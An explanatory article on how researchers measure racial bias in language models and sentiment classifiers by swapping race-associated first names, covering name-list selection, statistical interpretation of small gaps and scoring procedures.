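# Race-associated first names and sentiment gaps in language models: how small differences are measured, tested and judged

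## What a name comparison measures and where the method came from

Researchers replace one first name in a text with another, leave every other word alone and compare the outputs to look for racial bias in language models and other software that reads text. For example, they might compare "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" with the same sentence about Amanda. Both sentences come from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) used the corpus to test 219 entries in a competition for rating emotion in tweets. The entries gave each sentence a score from 0 to 1, some for how positive it was and others for the strength of one emotion, such as sadness. The Ebony and Amanda sentences are otherwise identical, so only the name can account for a difference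 between their scores.

A single pair of names would be weak evidence, partly because "ebony" is also an ordinary English word. For each sentence, Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the scores over twenty African American names and over twenty European American names, then compared the two averages. A name is race-associated if most people who have it belong to one racial or ethnic group, or if people perceive it as belonging to that group. A sentiment score is a number for how positive or negative a text is (many papers call it valence). The gap is the average score with one group's names minus the average with the other's.

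### From job applications to chatbots

The method comes from labour economics. Economists could not tell from survey data whether employers treat Black and White applicants differently, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. Some instead ran audit studies, which sent matched pairs of actors to interview for the same job. But training could not remove every difference between two people, and the actors knew the purpose of the study and might behave in ways that confirmed it. Audit studies were also expensive, so most had few pairs, and one bad match could largely determine the result. A correspondence test avoids these problems by sending employers written applications from fictitious applicants. Researchers began using it in about 1970, at first mainly in the United Kingdom.

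Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran such a test in Boston and Chicago. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and usually sent each employer two from each pool. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in a Chicago street survey did not readily associate with a race. Random assignment meant that the résumés behind the two sets of names were equally good on average.

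The researchers sent employers 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names and 2,435 with African-American-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the others, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. That is about one callback for every ten applications, compared with one for every fifteen. In these data, a White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of work experience did. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names. Most employers did not contribute to the gap, because 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks at all. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding names.

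Bertrand and Mullainathan listed several limits of their study. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, some employers may not have noticed the names, and the results may not hold for African Americans whose names are not distinctive. Names may also signal social class, but they found no sign that names more common among children of less educated mothers drew fewer callbacks. Among women's names, callback rates ranged from 2.2% (Aisha) to 9.6% (Ebony) for African-American-sounding names and from 7.9% (Emily) to 13.1% (Kristen) for White-sounding names, so a study that compared only Ebony with Emily would have found the reverse of the overall result. With only about 200 résumés for each of these names, chance alone could explain the spread among the White-sounding names, but a statistical test gave evidence against that explanation for the African-American-sounding names.

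A later and much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021), found a smaller gap in the same direction. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 large companies, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), an audit of hiring by language models, uses a list of names from Kline and colleagues that extends the 2004 list.

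The same names reached computer science through research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses therefore end up close together. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) took the names from the résumé study and used their Word Embedding Association Test to measure whether each group lay closer to pleasant words such as "joy" or to unpleasant ones such as "agony". The European American names lay closer to the pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were measuring nearness to words instead of employers' decisions, and they presented the link between the two as an assumption.

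Differences between names in word embeddings can carry over into sentiment scores. *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial from ConceptNet, which publishes word embeddings, trained a simple classifier on standard lists of positive and negative words. On a scale where zero is neutral, the classifier gave "My name is Emily" a score of 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" a score of −0.47. The difference came from the embeddings, since nobody had labelled either name as good or bad.

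Researchers later used name comparisons to test chatbots. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI cited the résumé experiment as a precedent and varied the name that ChatGPT had on file for its user. Other researchers have run name comparisons on hiring, salary recommendations, lending and medical triage, with conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites several audits in which models disadvantaged names associated with racial minorities. It also cites an audit with an analysis plan fixed in advance, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

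An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare different résumés and rely on chance to even out the differences. Researchers can give a model identical text under both names. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a study has to separate that variation from the effect of the name.

### Three things a study can measure

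Name comparisons differ in what produces the score. In the simplest kind, a model reads a text containing a name and scores it. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put race-associated names into 211 short biographical texts and had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about the person described. When asked whether the person was aggressive, 18 of the 19 models answered "yes" more often for Black-associated names. The difference averaged 0.012, or 1.2 extra "yes" answers per hundred, and was significant for only one model after correction for the number of tests.

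A second kind of study uses a separate program to score the tone of what a model writes about a named person. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. They then scored the summaries with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from a word list on a scale from −1 to 1. Average sentiment differed by less than 0.01 between any two of eight race-and-gender groups. Almost all the summaries (99.6%) left out the applicant's first name, so the names themselves could hardly have affected the scores, and any gap came from the rest of the wording.

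The name can also belong to the user. Eloundou and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request under different user names, with another language model as judge. They found no significant differences in answer quality between racial groups. They also counted pairs of answers that would amount to a harmful stereotype, but chance alone can produce such pairs. When one user asked for "ECE" projects, ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. If it gave each answer half the time whatever the name, a quarter of random pairs would still show education for a woman and engineering for a man. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of pairs with the reverse pattern. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of human raters on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones, which makes the racial results harder to interpret.

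In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) make their main distinction between studies in which the name belongs to someone the model judges or describes and studies in which it belongs to the user. They argue that results from one kind of study cannot substitute for results from the other. A model might never rank a Black applicant lower and still give some users more hesitant career advice. Similarly, if a model gives a sentence a slightly lower sentiment score because it contains the name Ebony, that does not show that the model writes less warmly about Ebony or to her.

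### How to read a small gap

An invented example can illustrate a few statistical terms that recur in all this work. Suppose a model scores 25 sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, each once with a Black-associated name and once with a White-associated name. Subtracting each sentence's score with the White-associated name from its score with the Black-associated name gives 25 differences. Their mean, the sum divided by 25, is −0.010, so the sentences scored one hundredth lower on average with the Black-associated names. The standard deviation measures how widely the differences scatter, and is roughly the typical distance of a single difference from the mean. If it is 0.030, we would expect about nine of the 25 sentences to score higher with the Black-associated name.

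Another 25 sentences would have given a slightly different mean. The standard error estimates how much the mean would typically vary between such sets. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, here 0.030 / 5 = 0.006. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, here from −0.022 to +0.002. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

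The null hypothesis is the assumption that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a mean at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis holds. Here it is 0.11. By convention most researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below 0.05, so this one does not qualify. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how large the gap is. The second point becomes plain when the mean and the standard deviation stay fixed and only the number of sentences grows:

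| Sentences | Mean gap | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.010 | 0.0060 | −0.022 to +0.002 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 0.0030 | −0.016 to −0.004 | 0.001 |
| 400 | −0.010 | 0.0015 | −0.013 to −0.007 | below 0.000001 |

The model treats the names the same way in every row. Adding sentences only strengthens the evidence that the gap is not exactly zero. The calculation is also valid only if each sentence provides independent information, and 400 near-copies of one sentence may not.

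Published results also show that a difference can be statistically significant but small, or much larger but barely significant. Nghiem and colleagues found statistically significant sentiment differences in two of the four models but called them negligible. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared career advice to users with different stated identities and found a sentiment difference of 0.20 between older female and younger male immigrants. That is at least twenty times as large as the differences Nghiem and colleagues found, but with 30 prompts it barely reached significance (p = 0.047). In the résumé experiment, the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points for the overall callback gap. For women applying to sales jobs, with about 500 résumés per group, the gap was 1.54 points (p = 0.35). Its interval runs from about −1.7 to 4.8, which includes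 both no gap and a gap larger than the overall one.

Most of the average gaps in sentiment are close to the invented one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found average gaps below 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, and they left open what a consistent bias of that size would do in practice. Gaps this small can matter. The callback gap of 2004 was only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it meant that the group with fewer callbacks had to send 50% more applications for the same result. That gap mattered because applicants needed callbacks and few got them. A sentiment score has no such consequence until somebody uses it to make a decision, and often nobody knows how much a shift of about one hundredth of the scale would change that decision.

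## Choosing names that signal race

A gap of one hundredth of the scale could come from race or from any other difference between the two lists of names. People with the names on one list may be older on average, or their names may be rarer in the model's training text. How many of these other explanations a study can rule out depends largely on how the researchers chose the names.

### Where the names come from

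The easiest way to choose names is to take them from an earlier study. Many researchers reuse the list from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which had nine names for each combination of race and gender. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also repeats any peculiarities of the list. A language model's training data may also include discussions of that experiment that use the names Lakisha and Jamal as shorthand for discrimination.

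Other researchers build lists from records that give both a person's name and race. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, used the voter files of six Southern US states, where people report their own race when they register. For each of 136,000 first names, their data show the share of people with that name who belong to each of five racial and ethnic groups. Tzioumis (2018) built a similar list from three sets of mortgage records, also with self-reported race. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, used Tzioumis's list and cite an estimate that it covers 85.6% of the US population. Elder and Hayes (2023) instead used the race that people associate with a name when they read it.

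Records show who has a name, and perceptions show what a human reader would infer from it. A language model learned its associations from text, so neither source is quite what a study of these models needs. The choice of source also greatly changes the list of names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took the 50 names most strongly associated with each race and gender from each of the three sources, and no name appeared in all three lists for any group.

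| Source | Link to race | Some Black-associated names | Some White-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenman and colleagues | Voters' own reports | Jadarius, Tyquan, Mamadou, Shameka | Avrohom, Colt, Kacper, Oakleigh |
| Tzioumis | Mortgage applicants' own reports | Roosevelt, Percy, Bessie, Hattie | Gunther, Shlomo, Stavros, Bronwyn |
| Elder and Hayes | Readers' perceptions | Jamal, Tyrone, Ebony, Mercedes | Brian, Scott, Karen, Debbie |

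The two lists from records contain many unusual names because the researchers picked the names most concentrated in one racial group. Nearly everyone called Avrohom may be White, but the name signals religion at least as much as race. The White men's names from the mortgage records include "Micahel", presumably a misspelling of Michael. The perception list has more familiar names, though its Black men's names include Johnson and King, which are better known as surnames.

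### Cut-offs, numbers and gender

A researcher who starts from records has to decide what share of a name's holders must belong to one race for the name to count as race-associated. Wolfe and Caliskan set no minimum and gave each name the race its holders most often reported. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, required more than 50%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, required more than 90% for the names they added when they expanded the 2004 list for their large résumé experiment.

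The same percentage cut-off can select names that signal race strongly for one group but weakly for another. Suppose that 70% of the people in a dataset are White and 15% are Black. A name that parents choose without regard to race will be about 70% White, so it passes a 50% cut-off as a White name even though it carries no information about race. A name that is 50% Black is more than five times as common among Black people as among everyone else. A 90% cut-off largely avoids this problem. Ranking names by share and keeping the top ones does too, but it favours rare names unless the researcher also sets a minimum number of people with each name.

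That minimum can determine which groups a study covers. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, took names that occurred more than 1,000 times in the voter data and belonged mostly to people of one race, then kept the 50 with the highest shares in each race-and-gender group. Fewer than 15 Asian names qualified, so they left Asian names out. An and Rudinger used the same source with a minimum of 200 occurrences and included 146 Asian names.

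The number of names per group varies widely across studies. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used five, Kline and colleagues used 19, and An and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues both used 50. With five names, one unusual name accounts for a fifth of the weight in the group's average. The number of names also limits what a significance test can establish, no matter how many sentences the researcher adds.

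Researchers need to choose names for gender as carefully as for race. An and colleagues asked models to write emails telling job applicants whether they had been accepted, and counted the acceptances. With women's names, the model Mistral-7b accepted Black applicants 2.28 percentage points more often than White ones (57.16% against 54.88%). With men's names, it accepted Black applicants 1.26 points less often (55.90% against 57.16%). A study with only men's names would have reached the opposite conclusion from one with only women's names, and a study with equal numbers of both would have found a gap of about half a point. If one racial group's list has more women's names than the other's, a difference between genders will also show up as a difference between races.

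### What else a name carries

A model may also link a name to a social class. Words about poverty tend to be negative, so a class difference between the name lists could lower one group's sentiment scores. Kline and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which people's perceptions of class varied about as much among names of the same race as between races. This variation lets a researcher rate each name for class and test whether scores follow the ratings within one racial group. Bertrand and Mullainathan made a similar check using mothers' education.

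A model can also associate names with class without scoring applicants differently. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common surnames and ten rare ones. When the models had to divide 100 points among possible schools or universities, seven gave significantly more points to high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common surnames. The largest difference was 62 points. The models then scored applicants whose records were identical except for the name. In five models, scores for elite and common surnames differed by less than 0.10 standard deviations, a margin fixed in advance, and the results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. The study tested surnames and selection decisions, so sentiment scores for first names could behave differently.

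Names also signal age. Bessie and Hattie suggest an older woman, and Oakleigh suggests a young child. A model may score a sentence about retirement or starting school differently because the name fits the situation badly. Kline and colleagues took their additional names from people born between 1974 and 1979. US Social Security records list the number of births for each name and year, which makes it possible to check whether the names on two lists were common in the same decades.

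A name can suggest that a person is foreign as well as signal their race. Mamadou and Fatou, for example, are common in West Africa, and Kacper is Polish. A model may respond to the suggestion of immigration or of a religion, which could raise sentiment for some names and lower it for others. The simplest check is to have people label each name's likely origin, then repeat the analysis without the names that most of them consider foreign.

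*Rarity in training text.* Wolfe and Caliskan counted names in the text used to train four early language models, or in the closest available copies. In English Wikipedia, the median White man's name appeared 28,455 times and the median Black man's name 21,857 times. For women, the figures were 5,968 and 1,566. White women's names were therefore much rarer than Black men's, which is another reason to balance gender. Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how close each name lay to pleasant and unpleasant words in Google's 2018 model BERT. Among minority names, the rarer ones lay closer to the unpleasant words. The rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49, where 1 would mean an exact match in order. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a coding error, but it affected a different measurement.

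This correlation does not show that rarity causes the unpleasantness, because the rarest names may also be the most distinctive of a minority, and race could then explain the pattern. A third list, of rare White-associated names, would help separate the effects of rarity and race. If these names score as low as equally rare Black-associated names, rarity is the more likely explanation.

*Number of tokens.* A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces (tokens) from a fixed vocabulary before a model processes it. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several fragments that appeared in many unrelated words in the training data. Those fragments could shift a score even if the model has learned nothing about people with that name.

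### Separating race from tokens

An and Rudinger designed their study to vary race or tokenization while holding the other fixed. They first confirmed, in a set of 5,748 names, that White names and men's names were more likely than others to be a single token. Then they sorted names by race, gender and the number of tokens BERT's tokenizer produced (one, two or three), and took up to 30 names from each combination, for a total of 686.

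They put these names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With Nichelle in the question, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3.4%. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 rates. They then took two groups of names and assigned each profile to the group whose centre was nearer. If the model treated both groups alike, about half of these assignments would be correct.

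For BERT, it was right nearly every time for almost all pairs of groups. It perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names when all of them were single tokens, so token count cannot explain that difference. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Their tokenizers split names differently from BERT's. Nancy is one token in BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" in the other two, so a token count is only valid for the tokenizer that produced it.

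The study is good evidence that both race and tokenization mattered in these older models. It does not show which group the models treated better, or how large a sentiment gap would result. An and Rudinger also did not match the names on frequency, so some of the apparent effect of race or tokenization may come from how rare the names are.

If a model treated Black people's names worse only because they had more tokens, the people with those names would still get worse treatment. How closely a researcher should match names therefore depends on what the study is meant to measure. Matched lists are the right choice for finding out whether a model responds to race itself. To find out how a model treats typical Black and White users, it is better to sample names in proportion to how many people have them, including the rare ones.

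### Do different lists give different answers?

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether a study's conclusions depend on how it signals race. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice about health, salary or the law, and the model had to answer with yes, no or a number. The right answer never depended on race. They signalled race in four ways: a first name in the chatbot's stored notes about the user, African American dialect, earlier conversations with users of that race, or a direct statement such as "User is a Black male". The names came from the three sources described above. The models were LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

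Different cues often led to conflicting conclusions. For health advice, GPT-5.2's rate of "yes" answers for Black users ranged from 0.7% below the rate for White users to 7.7% above it. OLMo2's salary figures for Black users ranged from 8.0% below those for White users to 0.6% above them. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A study using one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about 32% of the time.

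Most of these conflicts, however, were between kinds of cue rather than between lists of names. Dialect gave a different result from the majority in six of the nine combinations and earlier conversations did in five, but names rarely did. All three name lists tended to give nearly equal results for Black and White users. Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each prompt's answer changed when they added a name, and these changes correlated at about 0.99 between the lists.

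That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that the choice of list hardly matters, because the changes for Black names and for White names also correlated at about 0.99 with each other. Much of the agreement probably comes from adding a line with any name at all, which doesn't show how well a list signals race.

When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, the models did not answer "Black" for most Black-associated names. GPT-5.2 gave that answer for 35.6% of the prompts with such names from the voter files, 11.9% of those from the mortgage records and 8.6% of those from the perception list. LLaMA did so for 11.2%, 4.7% and 4.7%, and OLMo2 never did. When the prompt stated the user's race directly, GPT-5.2 and LLaMA were right more than 99% of the time. A gap near zero may therefore mean that a model treats the groups equally, or that the names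 barely signalled race to it. The guesses cannot show which explanation is right, because a cue can change a model's answers even if the model does not guess race from it. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect either, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model.

Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven models and about 10.5 million responses. Average answers were highly correlated across six kinds of cue, but the differences between groups changed with the cue and were larger when the cue was very explicit. The researchers took names from North Carolina voter records with a 90% cut-off and controlled for age and gender, so their name lists were better matched than the three above.

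### How much race matters beside other traits

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared race directly with other traits. They ran small models on their own computers and asked them which of two names better fitted the blank in each of 30 sentences, such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion". The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. The researchers mention six models in the abstract but report results for five, with 60,000 answers from each, and the versions given for two of the models differ between the paper's tables.

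The order of the two names mattered most. Every model favoured the first name, by odds between 2.5 and 22 to 1. Bhetwal and colleagues then estimated how each trait shifted the choice, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no effect.

| Trait of the name | Range of effects across five models |
|---|---|
| More female | 0.25 to 0.79 |
| Older | −0.07 to 0.64 |
| More popular | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| More strongly White-associated | −0.06 to 0.19 |

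Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all the models leaned towards White-associated names, but the estimates for two of the five were slightly negative. They saw no clear relation between token count and choice, though they judged this from a graph without testing it.

Race ranked low partly because of the study's design. The researchers wrote the sentences to suggest age or gender, and a sentence about a twentieth school reunion ought to favour an older name. They also balanced the pairs by decade and gender but not by race, and lists of the most popular US names contain few that are strongly Black-associated. The results still show that gender, age and popularity can have effects at least as large as those of race, so leaving them unbalanced is risky.

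The best evidence that names associated with the same race and sex are treated alike comes from a study of employers. Kline and colleagues used 76 first names, 19 for each combination of race and sex, and sent about 1,100 applications per name. Within each of the four groups, they found no significant differences between names in how often employers made contact (the smallest p-value was 0.24). After removing the variation expected from chance, they estimated that the standard deviation of contact rates was 1.0 percentage point across all 76 names and 1.1 points across the four group averages. The true value of the second figure cannot exceed that of the first, so the estimates contain some error, but they suggest that names within a group differ little. When Kline and colleagues ranked the names by contact rate without using race, 30 of the top 38 were White-associated.

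If class or rarity had strongly affected employers, contact rates should have varied with them among names of the same race and sex. The lack of such variation is more convincing than the spread among Black women's names in the much smaller 2004 experiment. It suggests that a list of common, highly distinctive names from similar birth years can work well.

Still, comparing names within a race only reveals the effect of traits that vary within that race. If nearly every Black-associated name on a list is rarer than nearly every White-associated one, rarity could produce the same pattern as race. Researchers testing language models also have to check for effects of tokenization and of word frequency in the training data, which don't arise in studies of employers.

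### A checklist for a name list

- Publish every name, its source and whether the link to race comes from records or perceptions.
- Fix the list before looking at any scores.
- Require a share of about 90% where the group has enough such names, and a minimum number of people with each name. Remove misspellings, surnames and names that are also ordinary words, such as Ebony.
- Use dozens of names per group if the source allows it, with equal numbers of women's and men's names, and report the gap for each gender separately.
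- Match the groups on birth decade and on frequency in a large body of text.
- Count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, and match on that too. Where matching fails, add rare White-associated names as a control.
- Collect ratings of social class and foreignness, and check whether they predict scores within each racial group.
- In a separate run, ask the model to guess the race that each name suggests.
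- Repeat the analysis with a second list from a different kind of source, and with each name left out in turn.

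## Putting the names into text and scoring the result

After preparing a name list, a researcher must choose the texts that will contain the names and the scorer, which is the classifier, language model or person that gives each text a number. The four common procedures differ in the source of the text and the scorer, so a gap in scores can mean different things depending on the procedure.

| Procedure | Who writes the text | Who scores it | What a gap may reflect |
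|---|---|---|---|
| Template scoring | The researcher | The classifier under test | The classifier's response to the name |
| Free writing | The language model under test | A separate classifier | The model's writing, the classifier's response to the name, or both |
| Rating or labelling | The researcher | The language model under test | The model's judgement of the person |
| User names | The chatbot under test | A judge, usually a language model | The chatbot's answers or the judge's errors |

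### Scoring short templates

The researcher writes sentences with a blank for the name, fills the blank with each name on both lists, runs the sentences through the classifier and calculates the gap. Kiritchenko and Mohammad produced their 8,640 sentences from eleven templates, some of which had a second blank for an emotion word.

Putting names into sentence templates takes the least work and is the easiest procedure to interpret, because a classifier normally gives the same sentence the same score every time. But a few short, artificial sentences stand in for everything people write, and their exact wording can decide the result. *Quantifying Social Biases*, a 2022 study of gender bias, reworded templates while keeping their meaning. In sentiment analysis, 33% of the reworded templates changed the result of a statistical test for bias.

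Templates can also push results in a consistent direction. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) tested templates that state a person's race with words such as "White" or "Asian" instead of using names. Their three collections contained sentences about heritage, culture and stereotypes; job descriptions adapted from Wikipedia ("A White cartoonist is a person who..."); and short statements about a person. Each sentence had a correct label of positive, neutral or negative, so the researchers could count mistakes. For each of six racial groups, they measured how often a model mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative, then subtracted the average rate across the groups. They did the same for negative or neutral sentences mislabelled as positive.

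They trained models from four families to classify sentiment, and also prompted six models to do so without extra training. In the first collection, most trained models misread sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them misread such sentences as positive significantly less often. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. Results for the other two collections were weaker or more mixed, but mostly in the same direction. Averaged over the collections, the difference between the highest and lowest group in negative misreadings ranged from 0.020 for Llama-3-8B to 0.207 for Llama-2-13B.

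Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the apparent bias against White people in these figures comes from the templates. American writers often mention a person's race when the person is not White and leave it out otherwise, a habit that linguists call markedness. "Black president" is therefore a more common phrase than "White president", and a model may handle the less common phrase badly. Two other findings fit this explanation. Words for heterosexual people and for men, whose sexuality and gender also tend to go unstated, produced similar patterns. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also notes that the developers of GPT-3 found lower sentiment in text about "White" people than about other races. The explanation remains a conjecture. Testing it directly would require training a model from scratch on text that mentions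 everyone's race equally often.

The finding does not transfer directly to names, because a sentence about Emily is ordinary English, unlike one about "a White cartoonist". A rare name in a stock sentence might still cause a milder version of the problem. As a precaution, researchers can also score each template with a phrase that doesn't signal race, such as "my friend", in place of the name, and see which group's scores differ from that version's. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, between "a CEO" and "a White CEO", but warn that text without a stated race probably represents a mixture of groups rather than a neutral point.

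### Letting the model write

In the free-writing procedure, the researcher gives the model an opening that contains a name, has it write many continuations, and scores them with a separate classifier. Unlike template scoring, this tests what a model produces, but it needs far more text because the model continues the same opening differently each time.

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for later work. The researchers wrote ten openings for names, such as "My coworker, Jamal, is a", and filled each with 17 men's and 17 women's names. The model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens for each resulting prompt, 340,000 in all, and a classifier scored the sentiment of each continuation from 0 to 1. The names included Jamal, Malik and Raven, but the researchers grouped them by gender and did not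 compare races.

They compared whole distributions of scores because two groups can have the same average and still get very different texts. Suppose every text about one person scores 0.5, while half the texts about another score 0.2 and half score 0.8. Both averages are 0.5. But if an application showed only texts scoring above 0.6, it would show none about the first person and half of those about the second.

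Huang and colleagues did not want their result to depend on one such threshold, so they averaged over all of them:

W₁ = average over all thresholds t from 0 to 1 of | P(score A > t) − P(score B > t) |

Here P(score A > t) is the share of texts about A that score above t. This quantity is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which equals the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the invented example, the two shares differ by 0.5 for every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and are equal elsewhere, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a sentence about a friend who was either a baker or an accountant. The texts about the baker were more positive, and the distance was 0.13.

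The distance has two drawbacks for measuring small gaps. It has no sign, so it does not show which group got the more positive texts. It also cannot fall below zero, so chance alone makes it positive. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two batches of 1,000 continuations of the same opening would lie about 0.014 apart on average. That is as large as many published gaps between racial groups, so a small distance means little until the researcher compares it with the distance between two batches for the same name.

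Published figures may also be based on different versions of the measure. One version by Huang and colleagues averages the distances between all pairs of names within each opening. Another measures the distance between each group's scores and the pooled scores of all groups. With two groups of equal size, the second version gives half the distance between the groups.

Researchers still use this approach. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) reused the ten-template design and the Wasserstein distance to compare nationalities and genders. In a similar study of race-associated names, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) scored résumé summaries, although they compared averages. But a summary has to follow the résumé, so the model has less freedom than it would when writing a story.

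*From Minds to Models* (2026) reports larger differences by racial condition. Three GPT models wrote 378 responses, 42 for each of eight racial groups and a control condition, and the scores ran from −1 to 1. The mean was 0.60 in the European condition, 0.45 in the African American one and 0.27 in the Middle Eastern one. The difference between the African American and European means (African American minus European) is −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.36 to +0.06 if the responses are independent. The interval is wide because the standard deviation within each condition was about 0.5. The control condition had a mean of 0.35, lower than most of the racial conditions.

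Free writing can also hide differences, because models tend to write cheerful stories about everyone and the sentiment scores then vary little. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) therefore added prompts that steered stories towards a wider range of tones.

Two stories can also be equally cheerful and still treat their characters differently, and a sentiment score could miss the difference. *Insidious by Design* (2026) compared stories that four models wrote about characters with South African names. Characters with Black African names usually lived in townships or on the edges of cities. Schalk, Jacobus and Hennie van Wyk moved among institutions that were already open to them, and one plan had the character join the engineering society at the start of his first year.

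A gap in free writing may also come from names shared with particular famous people. *You are grounded!* (2020) tested older models by having them complete sentences that began with a first name and "is a". Many of the names with the most negative endings belonged to people in the news, mainly US politicians. A list that happens to include a few of these names could show a gap that has little to do with race.

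Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found that tests that score a model's open-ended writing readily gave contradictory results when researchers changed the prompts, the measure, the scoring tool or the method of sampling text.

### When the scorer reacts to the name

Suppose a model writes "Emily is a reliable colleague" and "Lakisha is a reliable colleague", treating both people alike. If the sentiment classifier scores the first sentence 0.70 and the second 0.67, the study will report a gap of −0.03 and attribute it to the model, even though the classifier produced it.

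The risk is real because classifiers are also trained on text that contains these names. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) tested widely used sentiment, emotion and hate speech classifiers by replacing names in existing texts with common names from different countries. The classifiers favoured names from some countries and scored names from less Westernised ones worse, often by a large margin. The study compared nationalities rather than racial groups in the United States, but the gaps Kiritchenko and Mohammad found in sentiment systems point to the same problem.

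A researcher can measure the scorer's contribution by scoring every generated text twice, once with each name in it. In this invented example, the model's writing also differs slightly:

| Text the model wrote about | Score with "Emily" in the text | Score with "Lakisha" in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Lakisha | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Scoring the texts as the model wrote them gives a gap of 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04. Changing only the name lowers the score by 0.03 in both rows, so the classifier accounts for three quarters of the gap. The remaining −0.01, which is the difference between the rows in both columns, comes from the writing.

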